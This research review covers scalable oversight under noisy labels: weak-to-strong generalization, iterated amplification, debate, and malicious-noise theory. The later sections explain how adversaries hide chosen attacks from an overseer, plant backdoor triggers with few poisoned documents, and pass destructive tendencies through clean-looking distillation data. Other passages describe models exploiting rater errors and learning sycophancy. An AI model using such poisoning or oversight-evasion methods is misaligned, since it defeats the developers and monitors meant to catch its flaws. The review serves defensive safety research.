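A developer who knew η(x) could correct the labels, but the noisy labels do not determine it. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example that fits a log line flagged 70 per cent of the time. The line could have a 100 per cent chance of being an attack, with an overseer who misses 30 per cent of such attacks. Or it could have a 70 per cent chance of being an attack, with an overseer who misses 10 per cent of attacks and raises false alarms on 23.3 per cent of harmless lines. Both cases produce the same labels. A harmless line that the overseer wrongly flags 70 per cent of the time would produce them too, and in that case the majority label is wrong.

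Collecting more labels for the same question can help estimate the overseer's error rates. With two possible answers, there are three unknowns: the probability that the line is an attack and the overseer's two error rates. The flag rate for single labels gives one equation, pairs of labels give two, and sets of three give three. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, three independent labels per question are necessary and sufficient to find the transition matrix.

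Even then, developers can't tell from the labels whether the overseer is right 90 per cent of the time about a line that is probably an attack, or wrong 90 per cent of the time about a line that is probably harmless. To decide, they have to assume that the overseer is usually right about that line, which is what they need to find out. The proof also requires every answer to have some chance of being true. In the permutation task, each question has one definite answer, so repeated labels show how often the overseer gives each answer but not which answer is correct.

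Researchers have proposed several kinds of extra information. *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* uses labels from several annotators, because one annotator's labels are "fundamentally insufficient" if even some of the noise depends on the question. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) adds a confidence score for each label. These methods can help if the annotators have different weaknesses, or if the overseer is less confident when wrong. But copies of one model tend to share weaknesses, and the misinformed overseer is equally confident about every line.

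Other methods assume that mistakes follow a simple pattern. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar questions have similar transition matrices, because people tend to mislabel similar-looking images in the same way. *MIND* (2026), which addresses mistakes made by models, assumes a limited number of error types, each with its own matrix. It can recover those matrices only if the right answer dominates each one, so it cannot identify an error type in which the overseer is usually wrong.

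### How often people are reliably wrong

Wei and colleagues' study of CIFAR images offers some direct evidence about human mistakes. Three workers labelled each of 50,000 images with one of ten classes, and about 18 per cent of the labels in each set were wrong. To test whether the mistakes depended on the image as well as its class, the researchers split each class into five groups of similar-looking images and compared the error patterns with artificial noise that depended only on class. The difference was far too large to be chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

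The agreement between workers also points to shared mistakes. All three gave the same label for 60.27 per cent of images and the right label for 59.79 per cent, so they agreed on a wrong label for about 0.5 per cent, or 240 images. If their mistakes had been independent and evenly spread over the nine wrong classes, this would have happened for only three or four images. Taking the majority label cut the noise rate to 9 per cent, whereas independent, evenly spread mistakes would have left about 6 per cent.

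In a harder version with 100 classes, the most common label was wrong for some entire classes, including pine trees, shrews and streetcars. A model that learned these labels perfectly would call most streetcars something else. But some apparent mistakes were reasonable. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, workers tended to choose "man" instead of the official label, "flatfish".

Wei and colleagues also built a difficult set of labels by choosing a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers had given one, which raised the noise rate to 40 per cent. A standard network trained on these labels was 78 per cent accurate, 9 percentage points lower than with artificial noise that had the same transition matrix. Networks also memorised the human mistakes more easily than the artificial ones, probably because people tend to err on misleading images. However, one noise-resistant method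 did slightly better on the human labels.

Zhu and colleagues got much better results from the same difficult labels. They used a pretrained model to describe the images, then trained a simple linear classifier on those descriptions without correcting for noise. The classifier was 95.7 per cent accurate, compared with about 98.7 per cent when trained on a single worker's labels. They estimate that the most likely label was wrong for at most 4 per cent of images, so most of the 40 per cent noise could be removed even though it depended on the image.

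An error rate of 4 per cent would be tolerable in many image classifiers, but in iterated amplification with ten independent subanswers per question, it would grow to 34 per cent after one round and 98 per cent after two. The 4 per cent figure also comes from photographs of familiar objects, which people can usually recognise. Most people could be wrong on a much larger share of questions in computer security or transit planning, where few know the right answer.

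### The dispute over predictable rater errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns to predict their ratings accurately would also learn these errors. He thinks this would be lethal in a sufficiently powerful system, because a system that maximised the ratings would seek out cases where raters err in its favour.

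On an online forum, critics of this argument cited Rolnick and colleagues' finding that networks can learn from mostly wrong labels, even when some wrong labels are more common than others. They pointed out that labelling a "1" as a "7" a fifth of the time is also a regular, easily described error. If networks readily learned such errors, accuracy should fall steadily as the errors became more common, but it changed little. The critics accepted that labelling mistakes could still cause serious problems but objected to treating them as an obvious cause of disaster.

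Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument drew the opposite lesson from the same experiment. Rolnick and colleagues never made a wrong label more common than the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. The defenders expected accuracy on the affected digits to approach zero once the wrong label became more common. They also argued that a network could learn the error without losing accuracy, for example by assigning a 20 per cent probability to "7" for every image of a "1" while still giving "1" as its top answer.

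One critic replied that, under this explanation, accuracy should not fall until the wrong label is as common as the right one, whereas in some of the experiments it fell earlier. The earlier drop probably occurred because noisy labels make training less efficient when data are limited. This would not change what happens when the wrong label is in the majority.

The defenders are right about questions that raters usually get wrong, as Zhu and colleagues' lower bound confirms. But the experiment cannot show how many such questions there are, because the researchers chose the noise. Plausible cases include a widely believed falsehood, a citation that no rater checks, and a software flaw too subtle for reviewers to notice. Developers could easily overlook these failures if they evaluate the model with the same raters. The experiment also provides little evidence about Yudkowsky's further claim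 that a powerful system would seek out rater errors, because an image classifier does not choose which images it receives.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute expect systematic human errors to be a serious problem for AI-assisted research on AI safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this research involves many tasks on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss. The paper adds that splitting a task into easier parts may not solve this, because nobody has a good method for combining pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

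Early results may also have overstated how well human oversight works. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods appeared to help people check a model's answers. They found that the evaluators knew things the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, AISI, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate some of these errors without finding them. The proposal applies to debate, in which one AI system, Alice, argues for a claim and another, Bob, argues against it. As in iterated amplification, the argument branches into smaller questions, and people answer those at the ends of the branches. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

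Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with his own. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions. Irving expects this to work exactly if both debaters have unlimited ability. With realistic debaters it is less clear, partly because Bob would have to work out in advance which answers to reject.

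The proposal also depends on how developers measure ε. People might be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally receive, but skilled debaters could steer the argument toward that 1 per cent. Iterated amplification has a similar problem even if nobody deliberately steers it toward such questions. Suppose disguised attacks make up 10 per cent of ordinary log lines but 30 per cent of the lines the overseer asks about. The misinformed overseer's model would then spoil 97 per cent of answers that depend on ten lines, instead of 65 per cent.

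Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. He also worried that Bob might have too much power. The questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to reject every answer Alice needs. Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate ε by paying for more careful answers from larger teams of experts. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. That would give the most protection against human error that still allowed useful progress, but people might still be wrong more often than ε allows.

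## What do stronger models learn from weaker supervisors?

A model that can recognise disguised attacks does not always copy an overseer's mistakes about them. Modern language models learn a great deal from text before being trained on a particular task. If a model can already tell an attack from a software update, the overseer's labels may only need to indicate which task it should do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small models as the overseer.

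They first trained a small model on true labels and had it label new questions. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels, which gave a ceiling for the student's accuracy. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovered:

r = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

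If r is 0, the student is no better than its supervisor, and if r is 1, it is as good as if it had learned from true labels. In one experiment with photographs, the supervisor was 56.6 per cent accurate, the student was 64.2 per cent accurate, and a student trained on true labels was 74.9 per cent accurate. The supervisor's student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so r was 0.42.

### Results by task

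The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The student was given three kinds of task: answering questions with two possible answers, converted from 22 language benchmarks; finding the best move in chess puzzles; and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

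| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | Effect of adding models of intermediate size |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Small gains |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Clear gains, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No gain |

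Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but results were weakest in reward modelling, which is probably the task most like an overseer's judgments. In chess, some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did when its only chess training was the games in its pretraining data.

### Which mistakes students copy

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, apparently because it learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later.

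Stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires the true answers. When Burns and colleagues instead chose the stopping point by agreement with held-out weak labels, they recovered 10 points less than the best point would have, probably because the held-out labels contained the supervisor's mistakes too.

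Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This result is encouraging, but it may not apply to human overseers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so human errors may be much easier for them to predict than a small model's errors.

Burns and colleagues used a set of science questions to test what happens when students can easily copy their supervisors' errors. They gave the supervisors only some of the features available to the students, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly. The students were then hardly more accurate than their supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' mistakes with the same number of random ones, the students became much more accurate than their labels. When they instead added random mistakes to the labels of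 a supervisor that the students could copy, the students learned to ignore the added mistakes and recovered about that supervisor's accuracy, but little more.

A more extreme test added a sentence to every question that revealed the supervisor's answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, although the supervisors were as accurate as before and had only become easier to copy.

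*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as an example of an error that models readily learn. If raters reward flattery, a model can greatly reduce its training loss by learning the simple habit of flattering them. The paper proposes giving the model a description of the evaluator during training, then substituting a description of an ideal evaluator when people use the model. This seems most likely to work for flaws that developers can describe, such as a taste for flattery, and would be harder to apply to an overseer's unknown blind spots.

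### Letting the student disagree

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues trained the student partly on its own answers. For a question with two possible answers, the training target was

(1 − λ) × supervisor's probability + λ × student's own answer

where the student's own answer is rounded to 0 or 1. The weight λ rose from zero to as much as 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student learned the task from the supervisor before relying on itself. Suppose the supervisor gives a log line a 20 per cent chance of being suspicious, but the student considers it suspicious. With λ at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so training now favours the student's answer.

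With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The loss reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. It was slightly worse than ordinary training for small students and did not help on every task. Because it strengthens the student's existing predictions, it can also reinforce the student's own errors.

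The method also needs an estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they rounded half of each batch to 1 and half to 0. Attacks are much rarer. If developers estimated the frequency of attacks from the labels of an overseer who misses disguised ones, the estimate would be too low.

Another option is to discard labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5 to 20 per cent of labels in which the supervisor was most confident, which helped when the labels were about 60 per cent accurate but not when they were 70 to 80 per cent accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) also frames the problem as finding which weak labels to trust. It warns that confident but wrong labels can destabilise training when the questions differ from those the supervisor learned on, as they would in iterated amplification, where the questions get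 harder every round.

### Correcting mistakes through similar examples

The theory of random noise cannot explain these results, because a trained supervisor gives the same wrong answer every time it gets the same question. A flexible student with unlimited data should therefore copy the supervisor completely.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can still do better than its supervisor. They call two examples neighbours if they are similar in some chosen sense, for instance if one text paraphrases the other. Their theorem assumes that the supervisor mislabels less than half of the examples in each true class, that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, and that mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property called expansion.

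A number c measures expansion. When the student correctly and consistently answers a large enough share g of the correctly labelled examples in a class, the neighbours of those examples include at least a share cg of the mislabelled examples in that class. The student gives those neighbours the same answer, which is right for them too. For example, if c is 0.85 and g is 0.95, the student corrects at least about 81 per cent of the wrong labels.

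The theorem turns this into a bound on the student's true error. Let α be the share of wrong labels in a class and D the share of labels the student disagrees with. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and does not disagree with too many labels,

true error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2)

Without expansion, the student's error is only guaranteed to be at most D + α. If α and D are both 20 per cent and c is 0.9, expansion lowers this upper bound from 40 to 13 per cent.

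Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. If the counts were equal, it gave no label. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representations of the reviews.

| True class | Labels that were wrong | Measured c | Predicted ceiling on student's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
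|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones, as the measured values of c suggested. An average over the two classes would have hidden this difference.

The student could also classify reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, which it had not trained on. Its worst error rates on these were 16 per cent for negative reviews and 29 per cent for positive ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Lang and colleagues prove a second bound for this case. The bound requires the unlabelled examples to have enough neighbours with right labels and enough with wrong ones. An overseer can therefore sometimes leave a question unanswered, as the overseer in the 2018 graph task did by returning "?", and let the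 student infer the answer from similar questions.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern the supervisor can recognise and a harder one that only the student can learn. For example, a log line might record both a known malicious address and an unusual sequence of file changes. The supervisor labels the line correctly because of the address, and the student learns that the file changes are also suspicious. The student can then recognise the same changes when the address is unfamiliar.

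This would not help if the misinformed overseer mislabels every line containing a certain kind of disguised attack and the closest neighbours of those lines are other attacks of the same kind. A student that treats neighbours alike would then learn the mistake more thoroughly. Developers can estimate c from a limited sample, but they need true answers to know which labels are wrong.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

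Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to how far it departs from its supervisor. Suppose the models predict numbers, and let d be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.20 and the trained student differs from the supervisor by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

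The proof is geometric. Training picks the available function closest to the supervisor's predictions. The set of available functions is convex if it contains the average of any two of its members, as it does when developers train only the last linear layer of a network. If the set is convex and includes the true function, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification with the usual training loss.

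Developers can measure disagreement without any true answers, which makes this result attractive for iterated amplification. But the guarantee depends on the student being able to represent the truth. If it cannot, some of the disagreement may come from the student's own mistakes. And if the student can represent the supervisor's predictions exactly, it will match them given enough data and gain nothing.

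Most theories in this area assume that the student has some advantage over its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger regularisation and earlier stopping as examples, and asks whether any such advantage is necessary. In iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues ran it, each version of the student model X had the same architecture as the one before, so greater capacity could not have been its advantage.

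### A bias that refinement leaves behind

A strong model can also clean the weak labels before it trains on them. In label refinement, developers show the model a question along with some of the supervisor's answers, have it write a new answer, and then train it on the new answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under their assumptions, refinement leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

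Somerstep and colleagues assume that the strong model already has several ways of answering, including the right one, and that good training would change only how often it uses each. Suppose it uses a right and a wrong method equally often, and the supervisor's answer is nine times as likely under the right method as under the wrong one. After seeing that answer, the model uses the right method 90 per cent of the time. If the model refined a million more labels this way, 10 per cent of them would still rely on the wrong method. They show that ordinary training on the weak labels also leaves a lasting error, because it mixes the supervisor's bias with the strong model's.

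They also describe an idealised method that avoids the bias. It sorts the strong model's answers into groups, one for each way of answering, finds the group that best matches the weak labels, and trains only on answers from that group. In a small experiment, they tried to teach GPT-4o-mini a particular persona from the outputs of smaller models. Ordinary training made its answers less accurate, while refinement kept them accurate but did not fully transfer the persona. The idealised method transferred the persona fully and kept the answers accurate.

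This method may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where the ways of answering are hard to separate. It also needs the supervisor's labels to resemble the right group of answers more than any other. The misinformed overseer's labels would match the group that treats disguised attacks as routine updates.

### Refining labels over several rounds

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, keep the supervisor involved throughout. Each round of their method has five steps:

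1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not see, so that it cannot simply repeat memorised mistakes.
4. Have the supervisor compare each new answer with the existing one.
5. Replace the existing answer if the supervisor prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15 per cent of the dataset per round.

At the end of the round, a new model starts from the original pretrained model and trains on the updated data, so earlier mistakes can affect it only through the labels that remain.

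Ye and colleagues compared label refinement with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the current model to favour the answers the supervisor prefers. They tested both on mathematics problems, database queries and safe instruction-following, using small models to supply the example answers and the comparisons. Over about six rounds, label refinement gave larger improvements in all four combinations of task and models, while preference optimisation gave little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse.

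When preference optimisation let the model move far from its starting point, the model learned to exploit mistakes in the comparisons. A strong penalty on such moves prevented this, but it also kept the model from unlearning mistakes in the original examples. With perfect comparisons, preference optimisation worked well under a weak penalty. Perfect comparisons also improved label refinement, whose labels became at least as accurate as a model trained on true answers.

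Performance fell when Ye and colleagues skipped the supervisor's comparisons and replaced a fixed share of labels each round. They argue that the labels will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones, but if they are less accurate, the supervisor has to be right more often. Suppose that only the old answer is right in 60 pairs, and only the new one is right in 40. A supervisor that chooses correctly 55 per cent of the time would accept 22 improvements and 27 new mistakes.

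The researchers also ran two rounds with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", described a forest that is missing from maps. Another worker replaced that answer with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Label refinement again improved the model more than preference optimisation did.

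In both rounds, workers chose the model's answer with at least moderate confidence more than 20 per cent of the time, but they chose it less often in the second round. The model may have had fewer improvements to offer by then, or its answers may have become harder to judge. The study provides little evidence about misconceptions that most workers share, because hurried people make many mistakes that they could recognise with more time or that another worker could catch.

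Repeated training can also improve the supervisor before it labels anything. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) train a series of small models on easy questions with known answers. The training of each new model focuses on the words that earlier models got wrong. Their combined predictions, weighted by each model's accuracy, then label harder questions for a larger student. The combined supervisors improved by up to 6 per cent on harder questions, but their students improved by at most 2.4 per cent. The method uses the known answers to find each model's mistakes, and iterated amplification has no such answers at higher levels.

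### Chains of growing models

A student can also become the supervisor of a still larger student. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, with two models of intermediate size between the first supervisor and the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles. The final student recovered more of the performance gap than one trained directly on the smallest model's labels, and the benefit was greatest for the largest students.

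Small steps helped in chess because students recovered a larger share of the gap when the gap was small. Suppose the first supervisor is 40 per cent accurate and the next three models have ceilings of 50, 60 and 70 per cent. If a direct jump to the largest model recovers a tenth of the gap, it reaches 43 per cent. If each small step recovers 40 per cent of the gap to the next ceiling, accuracy rises to 44, then 50, then 58 per cent. On the language and reward-modelling tasks, larger gaps did not reduce the share recovered, so there was less to gain from small steps.

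More recent evidence is less favourable. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested eight chains of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Only the smallest model learned the task through reinforcement learning. In each later step, the student wrote its own answers and learned from the probability its teacher assigned to each word.

| Final student | Best accuracy through a chain | Best accuracy directly from the smallest model |
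|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 70.0–71.3% | 72.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | 76.8% | 77.7% |

Every chain did slightly worse than direct training, and longer chains ended slightly below shorter ones, though errors did not grow explosively. Reinforcement learning on the student itself gave better results than learning from any weak teacher.

### How a chain differs from amplification

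In a chain, each supervisor answers questions alone, and any improvement comes from what the next, larger model already knows. In iterated amplification, the supervisor also improves between rounds. Burns and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary because amplification improves the supervision and the other approach helps a model go beyond it.

The difference greatly affects how errors grow. In a chain, each label contains one answer from the previous model, so m is 1. If the student's ceiling is close to perfect, a share 1 − r of the supervisor's error survives each step. Recovering half the gap every time (r = 0.5) would reduce a failure rate of 8 per cent to 1 per cent after three steps. The improvement would probably slow, because the errors that survive one step are likely to be the easiest to copy in the next.

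Amplification multiplies the surviving share of failures, 1 − r, by the number of subquestions per question, m, so failures grow if m(1 − r) is above 1. If r is 50 per cent, failures grow with more than two subquestions per question. If r is 80 per cent, they grow with more than five, and at the 10 per cent typical of reward modelling, two are already too many. With ten subquestions, failures would double every round even at the 80 per cent that Burns and colleagues achieved with the confidence loss.

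These limits may be optimistic, because they come from students much larger than their supervisors. When X learns from labels built from the previous X's answers, it has roughly the same knowledge and gaps as that version, so it is less likely to detect a wrong label unless how the overseer splits the question provides a check that neither version could make alone.

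## What if the mistakes are chosen to do harm?

An honest overseer can still end up with labels corrupted by someone else. The overseer takes its subanswers from X, which may behave well on nearly every question and badly on a few. If each question has ten subquestions, a flaw in one in 1,000 of X's answers can affect about one label in 100. Outsiders may also supply some of the data. Developers collect much of a language model's early training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. They often use contractors for later examples, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that an attacker could place people among those contractors.

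Worst-case results matter even when nobody intends harm, because an overseer's ordinary mistakes might happen to fall where they do the most damage. Developers who don't know where the mistakes fall can't rule that out. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) covers attacks and also accidents such as hardware faults, which may be rare but can corrupt data in unpredictable ways.

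### Malicious noise

In malicious noise, a model that Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − μ. Otherwise an adversary supplies it, choosing both the question and the label. The adversary knows the true answers, how often each question comes up and the learner's current state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that a learner that always gives the same answer to the same question cannot guarantee a failure rate below

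μ/(1 − μ)

This limit applies to almost any set of candidate rules, however much data the learner has.

The proof relies on two possible truths that produce identical training data. Suppose that μ is 1 per cent and the learner receives 10,000 labelled log lines, of which 9,900 are genuine. Rules A and B agree on every line except one kind, which accounts for 100 of the genuine lines. Rule A classes that kind as suspicious and rule B as harmless. The adversary adds 100 more lines of the same kind, with the opposite label:

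| Lines of the disputed kind | If rule A is true | If rule B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 100 suspicious | 100 harmless |
| From the adversary | 100 harmless | 100 suspicious |
| Seen by the learner | 100 of each | 100 of each |

The learner cannot tell which rule is true. Whichever answer it gives for these lines would be wrong on all of them under one of the two rules. These lines make up 100/9,900, or 1.01 per cent, of genuine lines. More data would not help, because both sets of labels would grow in proportion.

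A learner with fixed answers can guarantee 90 per cent accuracy only if malicious examples make up less than 9.1 per cent of the data. But if the noise is random, enough labels make up for any noise rate below 50 per cent.

Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples comes close to the limit of μ/(1 − μ). A learner that sometimes answers at random can do better. In the example, flipping a coin for each disputed line gives an expected failure rate of about 0.5 per cent under either rule. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that a learner can always get close to half that limit this way, with a reasonable amount of data.

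### Nasty noise

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) considers a stronger adversary, one that sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which examples to replace, up to a share of about μ. Against this adversary, no learner that gives fixed answers can guarantee a failure rate below 2μ.

The limit doubles because the adversary can now remove correct labels as well as add wrong ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 lines are of the disputed kind. If the adversary relabels 100 of them, 100 correct labels and 100 wrong ones remain, and the learner may get all 200 lines wrong. This attack changes only labels, so checking that the questions are genuine would not lower the limit.

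Such a check does help a learner that can randomise. Blanc shows that the best possible failure rate is then 1.5μ if the adversary can replace whole examples, and μ if the adversary can change only labels. A learner can also reach μ against an adversary who replaces whole examples if it is given the normal frequency of each kind of question, because it can then detect an unusual number of one kind. A clean sample of unlabelled questions provides enough information for this. In iterated amplification, developers could keep an untouched copy of the questions they sampled, though Blanc's method for using it is not yet computationally efficient.

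The 2μ limit also depends on a question, or a group of indistinguishable ones, appearing many times in the data. Blanc points out that a learner could often memorise the answers to such questions instead. If no question is that common, a learner with fixed answers can do about as well as one that randomises.

### One per cent after a full round

Suppose the adversary controls 1 per cent of the examples in one distillation, and the overseer then builds each new answer from ten of the model's answers. If one wrong subanswer spoils the result and the subquestions are independent, the worst cases are:

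| Noise | Learner | Model's failure rate | Failure rate after combining ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Fixed answers | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| Malicious | Can randomise | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Nasty | Fixed answers | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| Nasty | Can randomise | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Nasty, question frequencies known | Can randomise | 1.0% | 9.6% |

In the first row, if the next model copies the labels exactly, 64 per cent of answers will be wrong after a second amplification, even if the adversary does nothing more.

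These figures assume that the overseer asks each kind of question as often as it appears in the training data. An adversary could do more harm by corrupting a kind of question that is rare in training but common among the subquestions the overseer asks. If every review of a log file includes one question of the corrupted kind, every review fails, even though the model still answers 99 per cent of its training questions correctly.

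### Why loss correction fails

Loss correction relies on the transition matrix T. An adversary can keep T exactly right on average while concentrating the errors on the lines that matter most.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 log lines record attacks. The adversary picks one kind of attack, which accounts for 100 of these lines, and labels all 100 as harmless. Every other label is right. The developers correctly measure the overall error rates as η₊ = 0.10 and η₋ = 0 and apply backward correction. If the current model gives every attack a 90 per cent chance of being suspicious, the losses are:

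| Attacks | Lines | Loss on the true label | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen kind | 100 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| All other kinds | 900 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| Average | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The corrected loss is right on average but wrong for both groups. For the chosen kind of attack, it equals the ordinary loss for the label "harmless", so the model learns to pass those attacks just as it would without correction. The resulting model is wrong on 1 per cent of lines, including every attack the adversary wanted to hide.

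Correction makes the adversary's work slightly harder. It lowers the threshold for flagging a line from 0.5 to 0.45, so the adversary has to relabel more than 55 per cent of a group, instead of just over half, to make the model pass it. With 100 changes, the adversary can now hide 181 attacks instead of 199. But the lower threshold also causes new mistakes on lines whose labels the adversary never changed. The model now flags a line with a 47 per cent chance of being suspicious, even though it is more likely to be harmless.

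A trusted set would reveal this attack if the developers looked at more than the average. Among 400 known attacks, about 40 would be of the chosen kind, and the overseer would have mislabelled all of them. But if only one attack in 1,000 were of the chosen kind, the trusted set would have a 67 per cent chance of containing none. Malicious noise can also include questions that never occur naturally, and a trusted set drawn from ordinary questions cannot measure the errors on those.

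### Why average accuracy can hide the damage

A small amount of poisoned data may barely change a model's average performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) explain this in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* for models whose training objective changes smoothly. Training on clean data brings the average loss to its minimum, where a small change in the model's parameters has almost no effect on the loss. The parameters shift in proportion to the poisoned share, but the average loss rises with the square of that share. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth reduces the shift to a tenth and the rise in average loss to a hundredth. A test of one specific behaviour could still detect the shift.

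Language models do not follow the square law exactly. In Halder and colleagues' training runs, the damage to average performance grew as a fractional power of the poisoned share, and that power varied with model size and training length. They suggest that rare but informative examples cause the difference.

Souly and colleagues tested how many documents it takes to plant a hidden flaw in a language model. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to their training text that were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it read a certain trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

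The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard benchmarks.

Adding correctly labeled examples does little to counter a trigger, because almost none of them contain it and so they rarely contradict the poisoned ones. The result is also consistent with Kearns and Li's limit, which concerns average failures on naturally occurring questions, because a trigger that never occurs naturally doesn't affect that average. But the trigger could easily appear when the overseer reviews log files, since an intruder can often influence what a log records.

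Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of them. They did not test whether a flaw introduced in early training would survive realistic safety training.

Some attacks need no trigger. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes attacks where about 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, sometimes only ten, target a single task. The attacker wants the model to insert chosen content whenever it does that task and to behave normally otherwise, so an average score over many tasks would give little warning.

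### When every label is right

A flawed model can pass on a harmful tendency even when its labels contain no visible mistakes. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher model to love a certain animal and then had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes began to name the same animal as its favourite.

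In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more dangerous trait. They trained a teacher to delete things when it could have archived or reviewed them, then had it plan harmless tasks such as writing reports. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a student on the rest. On 100 new tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model.

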